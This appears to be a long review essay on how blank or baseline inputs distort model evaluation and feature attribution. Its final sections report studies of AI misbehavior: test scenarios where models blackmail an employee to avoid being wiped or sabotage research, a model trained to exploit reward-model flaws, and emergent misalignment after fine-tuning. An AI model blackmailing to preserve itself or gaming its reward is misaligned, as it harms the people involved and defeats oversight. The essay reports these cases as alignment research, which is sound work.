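The distinction also matters for research on what happens inside models. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a mirage may arise either because a model answers from the text alone or because it builds an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. The researchers labeled an answer given with a picture as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without it. But a model that used the picture would get the same label if its guess without the picture happened to match. The researchers treat the label as a stand-in for real mirages and leave causal tests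 of the two explanations to future work.

### Is success without the question a flaw?

Some models can also choose the right option without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* tested this in 2024 by showing language models only the answer options. If the options contained no clues to the answer, accuracy should be close to that of always choosing the most common answer letter, but some models did significantly better.

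In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 models, asking them to reason step by step in one condition and to answer directly in another. All scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

The model correctly answered one poorly written question without seeing it. The question asked which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model picked the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

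In other cases, the model worked out what the question probably was and then answered it. Among ARC answers that used this strategy, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Guessing the missing question takes knowledge of science, so succeeding this way does not necessarily mean that the benchmark is flawed or the model incompetent. The evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. The researchers checked, for example, that the reasoning mentioned clues they had planted, but they still treat the reasoning only as soft evidence.

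### When a model fails without the missing part

A low score on a partial input can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with an obvious shortcut that no partial-input baseline could find. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination gave the answer:

| Code word in the premise | Implies | Contradicts | Neither |
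|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | F | D |
| C | D | B | F |
| E | F | D | B |

A premise with the code word A can go with any of the three answers, and so can a hypothesis with the code word B. Neither code word predicts the answer by itself, but when A and B appear together, the answer is always "implies". A model that receives both sentences can get every answer right without using the meaning of either one.

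A similar shortcut exists in real data. A model given only the SNLI hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the extra word solved 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. For instance, the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" false when the extra word was "camera", probably because the children in front of cameras in its training examples were usually smiling. A person couldn't judge the relation between the sentences from one noun of the premise, but the model had learned which words tend to occur together.

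If a model's accuracy falls to chance without X-rays, it must be using something in them, but this could be a hospital's label in the corner rather than the patient's lungs. To test this, a researcher could cover the label, or alter the lungs in the image and leave the label alone.

### White pictures and a preference for "the same"

A blank input can also show which answer a model favors in advance. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 112 models frames from short videos in which, for example, someone spreads out a row of coins. The models had to say whether the amount was the same as before, or the same as in a comparison row. The amounts were the same in half of the videos and different in matched controls. Six people answered 98% of a sample correctly, while the models' average accuracies ranged from about 20% to 69%,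 with chance at 33%.

Models that did better on the videos with equal amounts tended to do worse on the controls (a correlation of −0.51). This would happen if the models differed mainly in how often they answered "the same". The researchers therefore replaced all the frames with white pictures for 62 of the models. Of the answers that had been "the same" with real frames, 85.7% did not change, and more than 70% of the other answers switched to "the same". With no pictures, the figures were 73.7% and about 69%.

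The models might have chosen "the same" only because they had to pick one of three answers, so the researchers repeated both tests on ten models with an added "I don't know" option. They report that the bias persisted. Part of the models' apparent skill on the videos with equal amounts was probably a preference for answering "the same".

Luo and colleagues also conclude that real frames made the models worse at recognizing equal amounts, because accuracy on those tasks was about 60% with real frames and 85.7% with white pictures. But the 85.7% is probably not an accuracy. The caption of their chart describes it as the share of "the same" answers that stayed the same, which is more plausible because a white picture contains no information about which answer is correct. The models still answered "the same" at least 71.5% of the time with white pictures, so they probably did score higher on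 these tasks without the real frames. That doesn't show they recognized equal amounts better, since a model that always says "the same" would score 100% on these tasks and fail every control.

### Correcting for the favored answer

A tester who knows which answer a model is biased toward can correct for that bias. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple method for doing this with GPT-3, which at the time often learned a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on details of the prompt. Changing only the order of four examples moved one version's accuracy on movie reviews from 54% to 93%. The model was biased toward answers that were common in the prompt, close to the end of the prompt, or common in its training data.

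To measure this preference, the researchers kept the examples and put "N/A" in place of the review. With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" is not a review. They then divided the probability of each answer by its probability for the blank:

adjusted score = P(answer | review) / P(answer | "N/A")

Suppose a real review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The adjusted scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". The adjustment effectively moves the cutoff for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In the main experiments, the researchers averaged the probabilities the model gave for "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a hidden word. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

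Calibrating a model with a blank input assumes that the blank contains no evidence of its own. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" made it answer "positive" too often on sentiment tasks. The method divides by the probabilities the model gives each answer for the blank, so "N/A" had probably shifted the model toward "negative", and the calibration overcorrected toward "positive".

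A model's answer to "N/A" also doesn't show preferences that come from the subject matter. GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection. On three tweet datasets, with no examples in the prompt, calibrating with "N/A" lowered GPT-J's average score from 56.0 to 30.9 out of 100, while calibrating with random words from the same dataset raised it to 65.9. Averaging over 20 random texts captures the preference that comes from the dataset's vocabulary rather than from any individual tweet, although the words still have some content.

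Blank inputs cause a different problem in tasks with two sentences. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Batch Calibration* that if both sentences are "N/A", the model may treat the second as following from the first because they are identical. Random words did not solve this problem in their tests, so they instead estimated the model's bias from its average output over a batch of real inputs. This works best if the batch contains the possible answers in similar proportions. If 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive, the average partly reflects that, and correcting for it would make the model label too many reviews negative.

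A blank input can reveal a preference only if the model gives a usable answer. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) gave the medical model MedGemma a featureless picture and asked which of nine tissue types it showed. When the prompt asked for a probability for every type and told the model not to comment or choose an answer, it refused every time. When the prompt asked for the three most likely types, the model returned a properly ranked list with probabilities.

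## Is any blank input neutral?

To find out how a model would classify a photograph without the cat in it, a tester has to put something where the cat was, and the network processes this replacement like any other input. Researchers call a value that stands for absence a baseline value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a baseline value can also occur in real input. For example, a black patch meant to represent a missing part of the photograph may also look like a black cat.

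Zero is the most common blank input. Each unit of a simple network, such as Elman's, adds a constant to its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. If every constant is 0 and the function turns 0 into 0, an input of zeros gives every class a score of 0, and softmax makes all classes equally probable. In most trained networks the constants are not 0, but Ancona and colleagues report that the scores are often still close to 0. They call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice.

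The meaning of a zero depends on how the developers scaled the data. In Ancona and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, so a zero was a gray halfway between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would have been plain background. Replacing a feature with zero also can't show its importance if it is already zero. If zero means black, replacing a black pixel with zero changes nothing, so the pixel's measured effect is 0 even if the model recognizes a black cat by its color.

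### Three ways to fill the gap

Let *f* be the model, *K* the features that the tester keeps, and *R* the features that the tester removes. The kept features have their real values *x_K*. There are three main ways to define the model's output without *R*:

Fixed baseline value: v(K) = f(x_K, b_R)

Overall draw: v(K) = E[ f(x_K, X_R) ]

Conditional draw: v(K) = E[ f(x_K, X_R) | X_K = x_K ]

The first formula uses the same values *b_R* every time, such as zeros or averages. The other two take an average, written E, over values that occur in the data. For an overall draw, the tester copies values for the removed features from a randomly chosen example. For a conditional draw, the tester copies them only from examples whose kept features match the current input. If the kept and removed features are independent, both draws give the same result.

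A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a model has two features that can be 0 or 1. In the training data they are always equal, and both values are equally common. The model computes:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10 |x₁ − x₂|

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The table shows what happens when the tester removes *x₂*.

| Replacement for x₂ | Values used | Average output |
|---|---|---|
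| Fixed value of zero | 0 | 11 |
| Overall draw | 0 or 1, equally often | 6 |
| Conditional draw | always 1 | 1 |

Depending on the replacement, removing *x₂* raises the output by 10, raises it by 5 or leaves it unchanged. Both increases come from the input (1, 0), which never occurs in training. The training data also doesn't determine their size. A model that computes x₁ + *c* |x₁ − x₂| fits the data equally well for any *c*, because the second term is always 0 in training. The three replacements then give outputs of 1 + *c*, 1 + *c*/2 and 1.

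### Should the replacement depend on the other features?

In this example, the conditional draw seems best because it never produces an impossible input. But Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that conditioning is a mistake. Their example also has two features that are always equal, but the model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and ignores x₂.

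They score each feature by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The tester starts with all features missing, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. For the input (1, 1), the average output with both features missing is 0.5. With conditional draws, adding *x₂* first raises this to 1, because *x₁* is always 1 when *x₂* is 1. Adding *x₂* second changes nothing. The Shapley value of *x₂* is therefore 0.25, although the model does not use it. With overall draws, it is 0.

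Janzing and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. Anyone who observes that *x₂* is 1 learns something about *x₁*, but typing a 1 into the program's second input leaves the first unchanged. Measuring an input's effect on the output means setting that input, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. This argument requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, only the fact that a program's inputs cause its output.

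Conditional draws also cannot distinguish this model from the one with the term 10 |x₁ − x₂|. Both models give the same outputs on all inputs that occur in the data, and conditional draws use only those inputs. The two models therefore receive the same scores, although one ignores *x₂* and the other's output changes a lot when only *x₂* changes.

One objection to overall draws is that they often measure how a model handles nonsensical inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, a 2020 paper that examines both sides, lists these unfamiliar inputs as the main drawback of overall draws. A dishonest developer could also exploit them by building a model that behaves differently on unnatural inputs, so that a test using such inputs fails to reveal that the model uses a person's race or gender.

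Some researchers also count it as an advantage that conditional draws give credit to features the model doesn't use. Suppose a lending model ignores an applicant's postcode but uses income, which the postcode partly predicts. Someone checking for discrimination may want to know that the postcode still predicts the decision. However, conditional draws require a model of how the features depend on one another, and that model can be wrong.

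Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these cannot settle the dispute. They used linear models, in which each feature is multiplied by a weight αⱼ, and defined a feature's true contribution as αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). Overall draws came closer to this value than conditional draws did, on artificial data and on movement data from smartphones. But for a linear model, the Shapley value with overall draws equals this formula exactly, so the definition already favored overall draws. Linear models also have no terms like 10 |x₁ − x₂| that could make unfamiliar combinations a problem.

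A different objection to conditioning applies to pictures. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) consider a model that identifies huskies by the snow behind them. If a tester removes the snow and has an image generator fill the gap to match the rest of the picture, the generator will probably paint more snow, so the information the model relied on is still there. If the tester removes the dog instead, the generator fills that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky".

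A tester needs overall draws or a fixed value to learn how a model would respond if someone changed one input and left the others alone. The strange combinations that result are part of that test. Conditional draws are needed to learn how much a feature reveals about the output beyond what the other features already reveal. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another option, which sets features actively but also counts their indirect effects through other features. This requires knowing how the features cause one another.

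Averaging over orders can hide a large effect. In the model with the term 10 |x₁ − x₂|, overall draws give *x₂* a Shapley value of 0, as if it did not matter. Adding *x₂* first raises the average output from 0.5 to 5.5, and adding it second lowers the output from 6 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

### When training says nothing about the blank

The arbitrary 10 in the example has a counterpart in real networks. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine training BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a tester replaces it with BERT's mask token, which marks a hidden word, and compares the two outputs. The mask token appeared in BERT's original training, but no example has ever shown whether it counts as positive or negative. BERT's output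 for the mask token therefore depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings.

Hase and colleagues object that people expect a measure of importance to reflect what the model learned from data, and part of this one does not. They do not dispute the measurement itself, which is how much this particular model's output changed when the tester replaced a word.

They also compared five ways of removing words: replacing them with the mask token, replacing their embeddings with zeros, deleting them and closing the gap, blocking the model's other positions from reading them, and averaging the model's predictions over likely words that another model filled in. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the sentence pairs of SNLI and on movie reviews, each with ten random starts, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Each method removed the same words, so any difference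 in accuracy must come from how they were removed.

The mask token and blocking worked best. With BERT on movie reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zeros than with the mask token. Filling in likely words produces the most natural text, but it was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This may be because a likely word can still be misleading. If the missing word in "The film was ..." was "dull" and the other model suggests "great", the review looks normal but has the opposite meaning.

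Hase and colleagues addressed this problem by including blanks in training. For each training example, they added a copy with the same correct answer but only 5% to 50% of the words. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the replacements. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

Such training ideally teaches the model to treat a blank as "unknown", because the loss is lowest when the model outputs the probability of each answer given the remaining words. The result resembles a conditional draw but doesn't require generating replacement words. It has the same drawback as conditional draws, since the model can infer a missing word's effect from the words around it.

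Training with blanks also changed how easy the models seemed to explain. One common test searches for a few words that are enough to keep a model confident in its prediction. It then subtracts the model's confidence on those words alone from its confidence on the full text. On SNLI, the best search gave a difference of −1.7 points for ordinary models, so they were slightly more confident with most of the text missing. The difference was 14.2 points for models trained with blanks. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push a model's confidence to an extreme. If so, the ordinary models scored better partly because the blanks were unfamiliar to them.

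### Missingness bias

Blanks can push many predictions in the same direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that an image model correctly classifies as "tumor". When they covered irrelevant parts of the scan with black patches, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. Over many scans, black patches shifted predictions toward "healthy" even when the patches avoided the central area, where tumors are most likely to be. Researchers call such a systematic shift missingness bias.

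Whether a blank input is neutral matters for any method that measures importance by removing features. For example, if black patches anywhere on a scan make a model more likely to classify it as "healthy", covering almost any part of the scan will lower the probability of "tumor". Irrelevant parts will then seem to be evidence for a tumor.

To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues count how often the model predicts each class on the original inputs and on inputs with randomly chosen blanks. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of predictions for class *i* without and with blanks, the bias is:

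Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The bias is 0 if the shares are the same. If a model predicts "healthy" for half of the original scans and 80% of the scans with patches, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5), or about 0.19.

A high value doesn't always indicate a fault. If 60% of the scans show a tumor and a tester covers all of them completely, the best guess for every scan is "tumor". The share of "tumor" predictions would rise from 60% to 100%, and the measure would be about 0.51 even though the model had guessed as well as possible. A model can also make errors and still get a low value, since equal numbers of mistakes in both directions leave the shares unchanged. The measure is most informative when the blanks cover only parts that should not affect the answer.

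Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without changing the model. They take the list of class scores *z* that the model gives an input with blanks, and compute new scores:

z′ = W z + b

Sridhar and colleagues choose the table of numbers *W* and the list *b* so that the new scores give the model's original prediction for the same input without blanks. For ten classes, the correction has only 110 adjustable numbers, and the usual training method reliably finds the best ones. The correction for "N/A" by Zhao and colleagues in *Calibrate Before Use* is similar but simpler, because dividing each probability by a constant amounts to adding a number to each score. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing features, because the bias usually changes with that share.

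They tested the method on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on inputs with blanks did, and it did not lower accuracy. On the brain scans, two common methods also became better at identifying the features that were enough to preserve the model's prediction.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the output rather than a deep flaw in the model. Their results show that a simple correction of the output can remove much of the measured bias, but a correction that uses only the final scores cannot recover evidence that the blank caused the network to lose in earlier layers. An explanation made with the correction also describes the model and the correction together. The method needs the model's scores, which some companies do not provide, and it can overfit if there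 are many classes.

Marking values as missing does not necessarily solve the problem. XGBoost, a program that builds models from decision trees, accepts inputs marked as missing, but on two of the medical tables this led to more bias than replacing the missing values with averages. If the training data rarely contained the marker, a model can have as little training on it as on a black patch.

### Do different blanks lead to the same conclusion?

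The choice of blank can change which explanation method looks best. These methods rank the pixels of an image by importance, and a common test called Deletion checks the ranking by replacing the most important pixels first. The faster the model's score for its prediction falls, the better the method's result. Picard and colleagues used Deletion to compare more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs, repeating the test with 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. The order of the methods changed considerably.

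Picard and colleagues prove that the problem also arises in linear models, so it does not come from the complexity of neural networks. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, a linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Setting the first investment to zero lowers the prediction by $105,000, while setting the second to zero lowers it by only $10,000. But adding the same random amount to either investment changes the prediction almost ten times as much for the second as for the first. The best explanation method therefore multiplies each weight by its input if the test sets inputs to zero, but uses the weight alone if the test adds noise.

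A related test called Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. Its rankings of methods were much more stable, but about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data, because the first steps show the model almost nothing but the blank. The stable rankings may therefore mainly reflect which methods most quickly produce images that resemble the training data.

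Picard and colleagues want a blank to remove information while keeping the image familiar to the model. They measured information removal by how far the model's scores fell, and familiarity by the distance to the most similar training image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing replacements did well on both, and those that removed more information also made the images less familiar. For most replacements, the model confidently predicted a class even when the image consisted of nothing else.

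They therefore computed a separate blank for each model by adjusting an image until the inputs to the network's last layer were as close to zero as possible. This blank offered a better compromise than the others. But the last layer still adds its own constants, so the model can prefer some classes even if those inputs are exactly zero. The comparison also somewhat favors this blank, because they designed it to produce low internal activity and then judged the removal of information by low output scores.

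Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compared blanks on a task where they knew which information the model had to use. They trained a small network to recognize strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "([])", until it made no mistakes. This requires matching each opening bracket with its closing one. They removed pairs of symbols and checked whether removing matching brackets had the largest effect. A score of 1 means it always did, and random results would score about 0.5.

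They then applied the same method to a version of RoBERTa that classifies English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. They checked whether the largest effects came from words that a grammatical analysis connects directly, such as a verb and its subject.

| Replacement | Brackets | English sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Padding token | not tested | 0.76 |
| Overall draw, each symbol or word separately | 0.82 | 0.52 |
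| Overall draw, all missing ones together | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Conditional draw | 0.96 | not tested |
| Bracket of the other type | 1.00 | not applicable |

The zero vector was the worst blank for brackets but one of the better ones for English. Overall draws worked well for brackets but no better than chance for English. The blanks differed much less on English under two methods based on Shapley values, and the English scores are harder to interpret because nobody knows how much RoBERTa relies on grammatical connections of this kind. Still, a blank that works well on a small test with a known answer may not work well on a large language model.

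Swapping bracket types scores perfectly because replacing both round brackets in a pair with square ones keeps the string correctly nested, like those the network was trained on. This kind of natural substitute works because the tester already knows the rule, which testers usually don't in a real investigation.

### Deleting information and inserting false information

A blank can lower a model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) separate in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The blank deletes information the model needs, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false information may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the rest of the input and cause internal states that never occurred in training. Only the performance lost to deletion measures how much the model needed the missing part.

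Li and Janson study parts inside a network, such as a single layer, but their definition also covers the embedding of an input token. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the part with whichever constant value does the least damage. If M(X) is the normal output for an input *X*, and M(X, a) is the output when the part has the value *a*, the method chooses:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

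L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Because *a\** is the same for every input, it contains no information about any particular input. Replacing the original value with *a\** also does at most as much damage as replacing it with zeros, the average value or random draws that ignore the current input. The damage from a random draw is an average of the damage from individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the least harmful constant. All of these replacements delete the original value completely, so any damage beyond that of *a\** must come from false information.

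No formula gives the optimal constant, so Li and Janson start from the part's average value and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the method on GPT-2-small with unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model correctly adds "John". For the median part of the network, the optimal constant did only 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the average value, and 18% as much as random draws. So for a typical part, most of the damage measured with those other replacements came from the replacements themselves.

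Li and Janson also compared these results with a more careful replacement, which takes the part's value from the same sentence with different names. This keeps almost everything in the sentence the same, but someone has to design suitable sentence pairs for every task. With the optimal constants, the ranking of the parts was nearly the same as with this replacement. The correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeros.

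The best constant can still insert false information. Consider the model x₁ + 10 |x₁ − x₂| again, with its two possible inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and let L be the squared difference between the outputs. Replacing *x₂* with a constant *a* causes an average loss of:

50 (a² + (1 − a)²)

Both *a* = 0 and overall draws give a loss of 50. The best constant, 0.5, gives a loss of 25. Deleting *x₂* removes no information, because *x₂* contains none beyond *x₁*. The entire loss of 25 therefore comes from the disagreement between the two inputs, which no constant can avoid.

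The optimal constant depends on the mix of inputs in the test, as does the batch average that Zhou and colleagues use for calibration. If most inputs are positive reviews, the constant may push the model toward "positive" and make the missing part seem less important. The tester should therefore choose the constant on one set of examples, measure the damage on another, and report which task both sets came from.

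A blank can affect a model even if it replaces nothing. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added an empty image to text requests. This clearly changed how readily the models refused in 17 of 22 model settings, making them stricter in 10 and more permissive in 7. Leaving the image out is not neutral either, since models in experiments by Asadi and colleagues described pictures they never received. Safety evaluators therefore need to test models both with a blank image and with no image.

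### How to choose and report a blank

No replacement is neutral for every model and question, but a tester can find out how much a result depends on which replacement is used. The following procedure combines the checks from these experiments.

1. State what absence should mean. Use a fixed value to compare an input with a particular reference, overall draws to find out how the model responds when someone changes a feature independently, and conditional draws to find out what the feature adds to the others.

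2. Check whether the replacement also occurs as a real value, and whether the model encountered it in training. A black patch may look like part of a scan, and the stored vector of an unused token may not be neutral, because training can shift it.

3. Run the model on an input that consists only of the replacement. If the model strongly prefers one answer, report this preference together with the main result.

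4. Replace parts that should not matter, such as the background of a scan. If the prediction changes, the blank is probably adding something of its own. Repeat this with different shares of the input missing, since the effect may grow with the number of blanks.

5. Repeat the whole test with at least one replacement of a different kind. Two shades of gray are too similar to be a useful check. If zeros and conditional draws lead to opposite conclusions, report both and explain which question each one answers.

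6. If a correction or additional training makes the blank less disruptive, report the results with and without it. The corrected or retrained model may behave differently from the one that people actually use.

7. Report the exact replacement value or the source of the draws, the number of draws, and whether missing features were drawn together or separately. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that a Shapley value is not fully defined until the researcher says how missing features were replaced. In their view, a result that changes with the baseline value is a failure only if the researcher does not state that value or presents the result as the only correct one.

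## What do unseen situations show about an AI system's values?

A model's values, as the term is used here, are tendencies that guide its choices across very different situations. Developers therefore need unseen cases to find out whether a model that behaves well in familiar situations will also behave well in new ones. A blank input can't show this, though it can show how much the model relies on one part of its input. If developers train a model on conversations in which it refuses to hide accounting errors, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn only to refuse when the topic is accounting. Both lessons fit the training conversations, just as "get the coin" and "go to the right" both fit every training level of CoinRun.

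Examples of good conduct do not always determine which values a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, then trained them further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). Two models given identical examples of good conduct could adopt different values, depending on the principles in the documents. A test that stayed close to those examples would probably have missed the difference.

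### Training against blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which AI models faced fictional ethical dilemmas while working as agents. In one test, a model reads company emails and learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this behavior out of Claude. The study mostly used models whose initial training predated the scenario's publication, so those models could not have read about it.

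The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
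| More dilemmas of the same kind, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI has nothing to gain. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. These conversations are much less like the tests than the other training material is, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas similar to those in the tests.

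The two approaches differed more clearly on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct on such audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A developer who trained only on the test-like dilemmas would have made the blackmail test useless as a warning sign without making the model much safer in other situations.

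The low rate of blackmail after training on advice is weaker evidence than it seems. When the researchers wrote the advice conversations, they started from a summary of the behavior that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests. They also compared many versions of their datasets on the same tests. Although the test situations were new to the model, the researchers could choose the training material that worked best on them. The separate audit is therefore better evidence that the training had a general effect.

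In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%, so the topic of the conversations alone was not enough to produce the lower rate.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contained no examples of an assistant answering users. Some of it imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, and some consisted of stories, not specifically about blackmail, in which AIs behave well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models started from an earlier stage of training, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table. Training on the documents also improved results on a shorter version of the audit, and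 the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good outputs.

The researchers tried stories because they suspected that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a drama and continued it as science fiction often would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct therefore depended partly on the name, as one would expect from a narrow habit. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

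### Does such training usually carry over?

Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most obvious method, training on cases like the test, failed in this way. They found better methods for one group of problems in a few models, but they say they do not fully understand why these methods work.

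*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more optimistic evidence. In the study, AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used for development, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. However, generalizing from some deception tests to another is a smaller step than generalizing from giving advice to acting alone under temptation.

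### A model that exploits its scoring system

Unseen cases can also provide evidence of a bad objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the kind of scoring system developers use to reward answers. They first taught the model about the flaws through documents, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents.

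Withheld flaws help show whether a model has learned a narrow habit or a general objective. Suppose the documents state that the scoring system wrongly favors answers that end with a proverb and answers that contain a table. The researchers then reward the model for adding proverbs but never for adding tables. A habit of adding proverbs would not lead the model to add tables. But if the model has learned to do whatever the scoring system favors, it can combine that objective with what it read and add tables too. That one objective would then explain many separate behaviors, including some the researchers never rewarded.

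Other explanations are possible. If the documents describe AI systems as adding tables, the model may be imitating that description without having any objective about scores. A withheld flaw may also resemble a trained one so closely that the model extends the trained habit to it. Or the second stage may have made the model more likely to act on anything it had read about itself.

Changing the documents would help separate these explanations. One version could state that the scoring system favors tables and another that it penalizes them, while both describe AI systems as adding tables equally often. A model that aims for high scores should add tables only after training on the first version. Models given only one of the two training stages would also be useful controls. Even the predicted result would show that the model aims for high scores only where it has learned about a flaw in the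 scoring system, and would not show whether it does so when no scoring system is involved.

Kutasov and colleagues hoped to use the same effect for a good purpose. They expected that after a model had learned about Claude's character in detail from documents, fine-tuning it on some of Claude's traits would bring out the others.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in situations unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the training set had 6,000 examples, and some of the model's answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. Misaligned answers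 made up 20% of the samples on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance.

As a control, Betley and colleagues used nearly the same flawed code but presented it as material for a computer security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The main difference was the apparent intention behind the code, so the code alone could not explain the harmful answers.

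In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with advice in eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice in the same areas did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

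A test of this effect must use questions outside the subject of the training. When Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) test a model trained on insecure code in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, they therefore do not count requests for malware. They tested eight models on 13 harmful training sets, and for 12 of these sets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misconduct, so neither the test questions nor the subject of the training could explain the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could also differ greatly in what they did wrong, so the overall rate doesn't show whether a model has become, say, more deceptive or more hostile to people.

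### Why does it spread?

One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model could already imitate. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal states before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they named "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Further training on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code.

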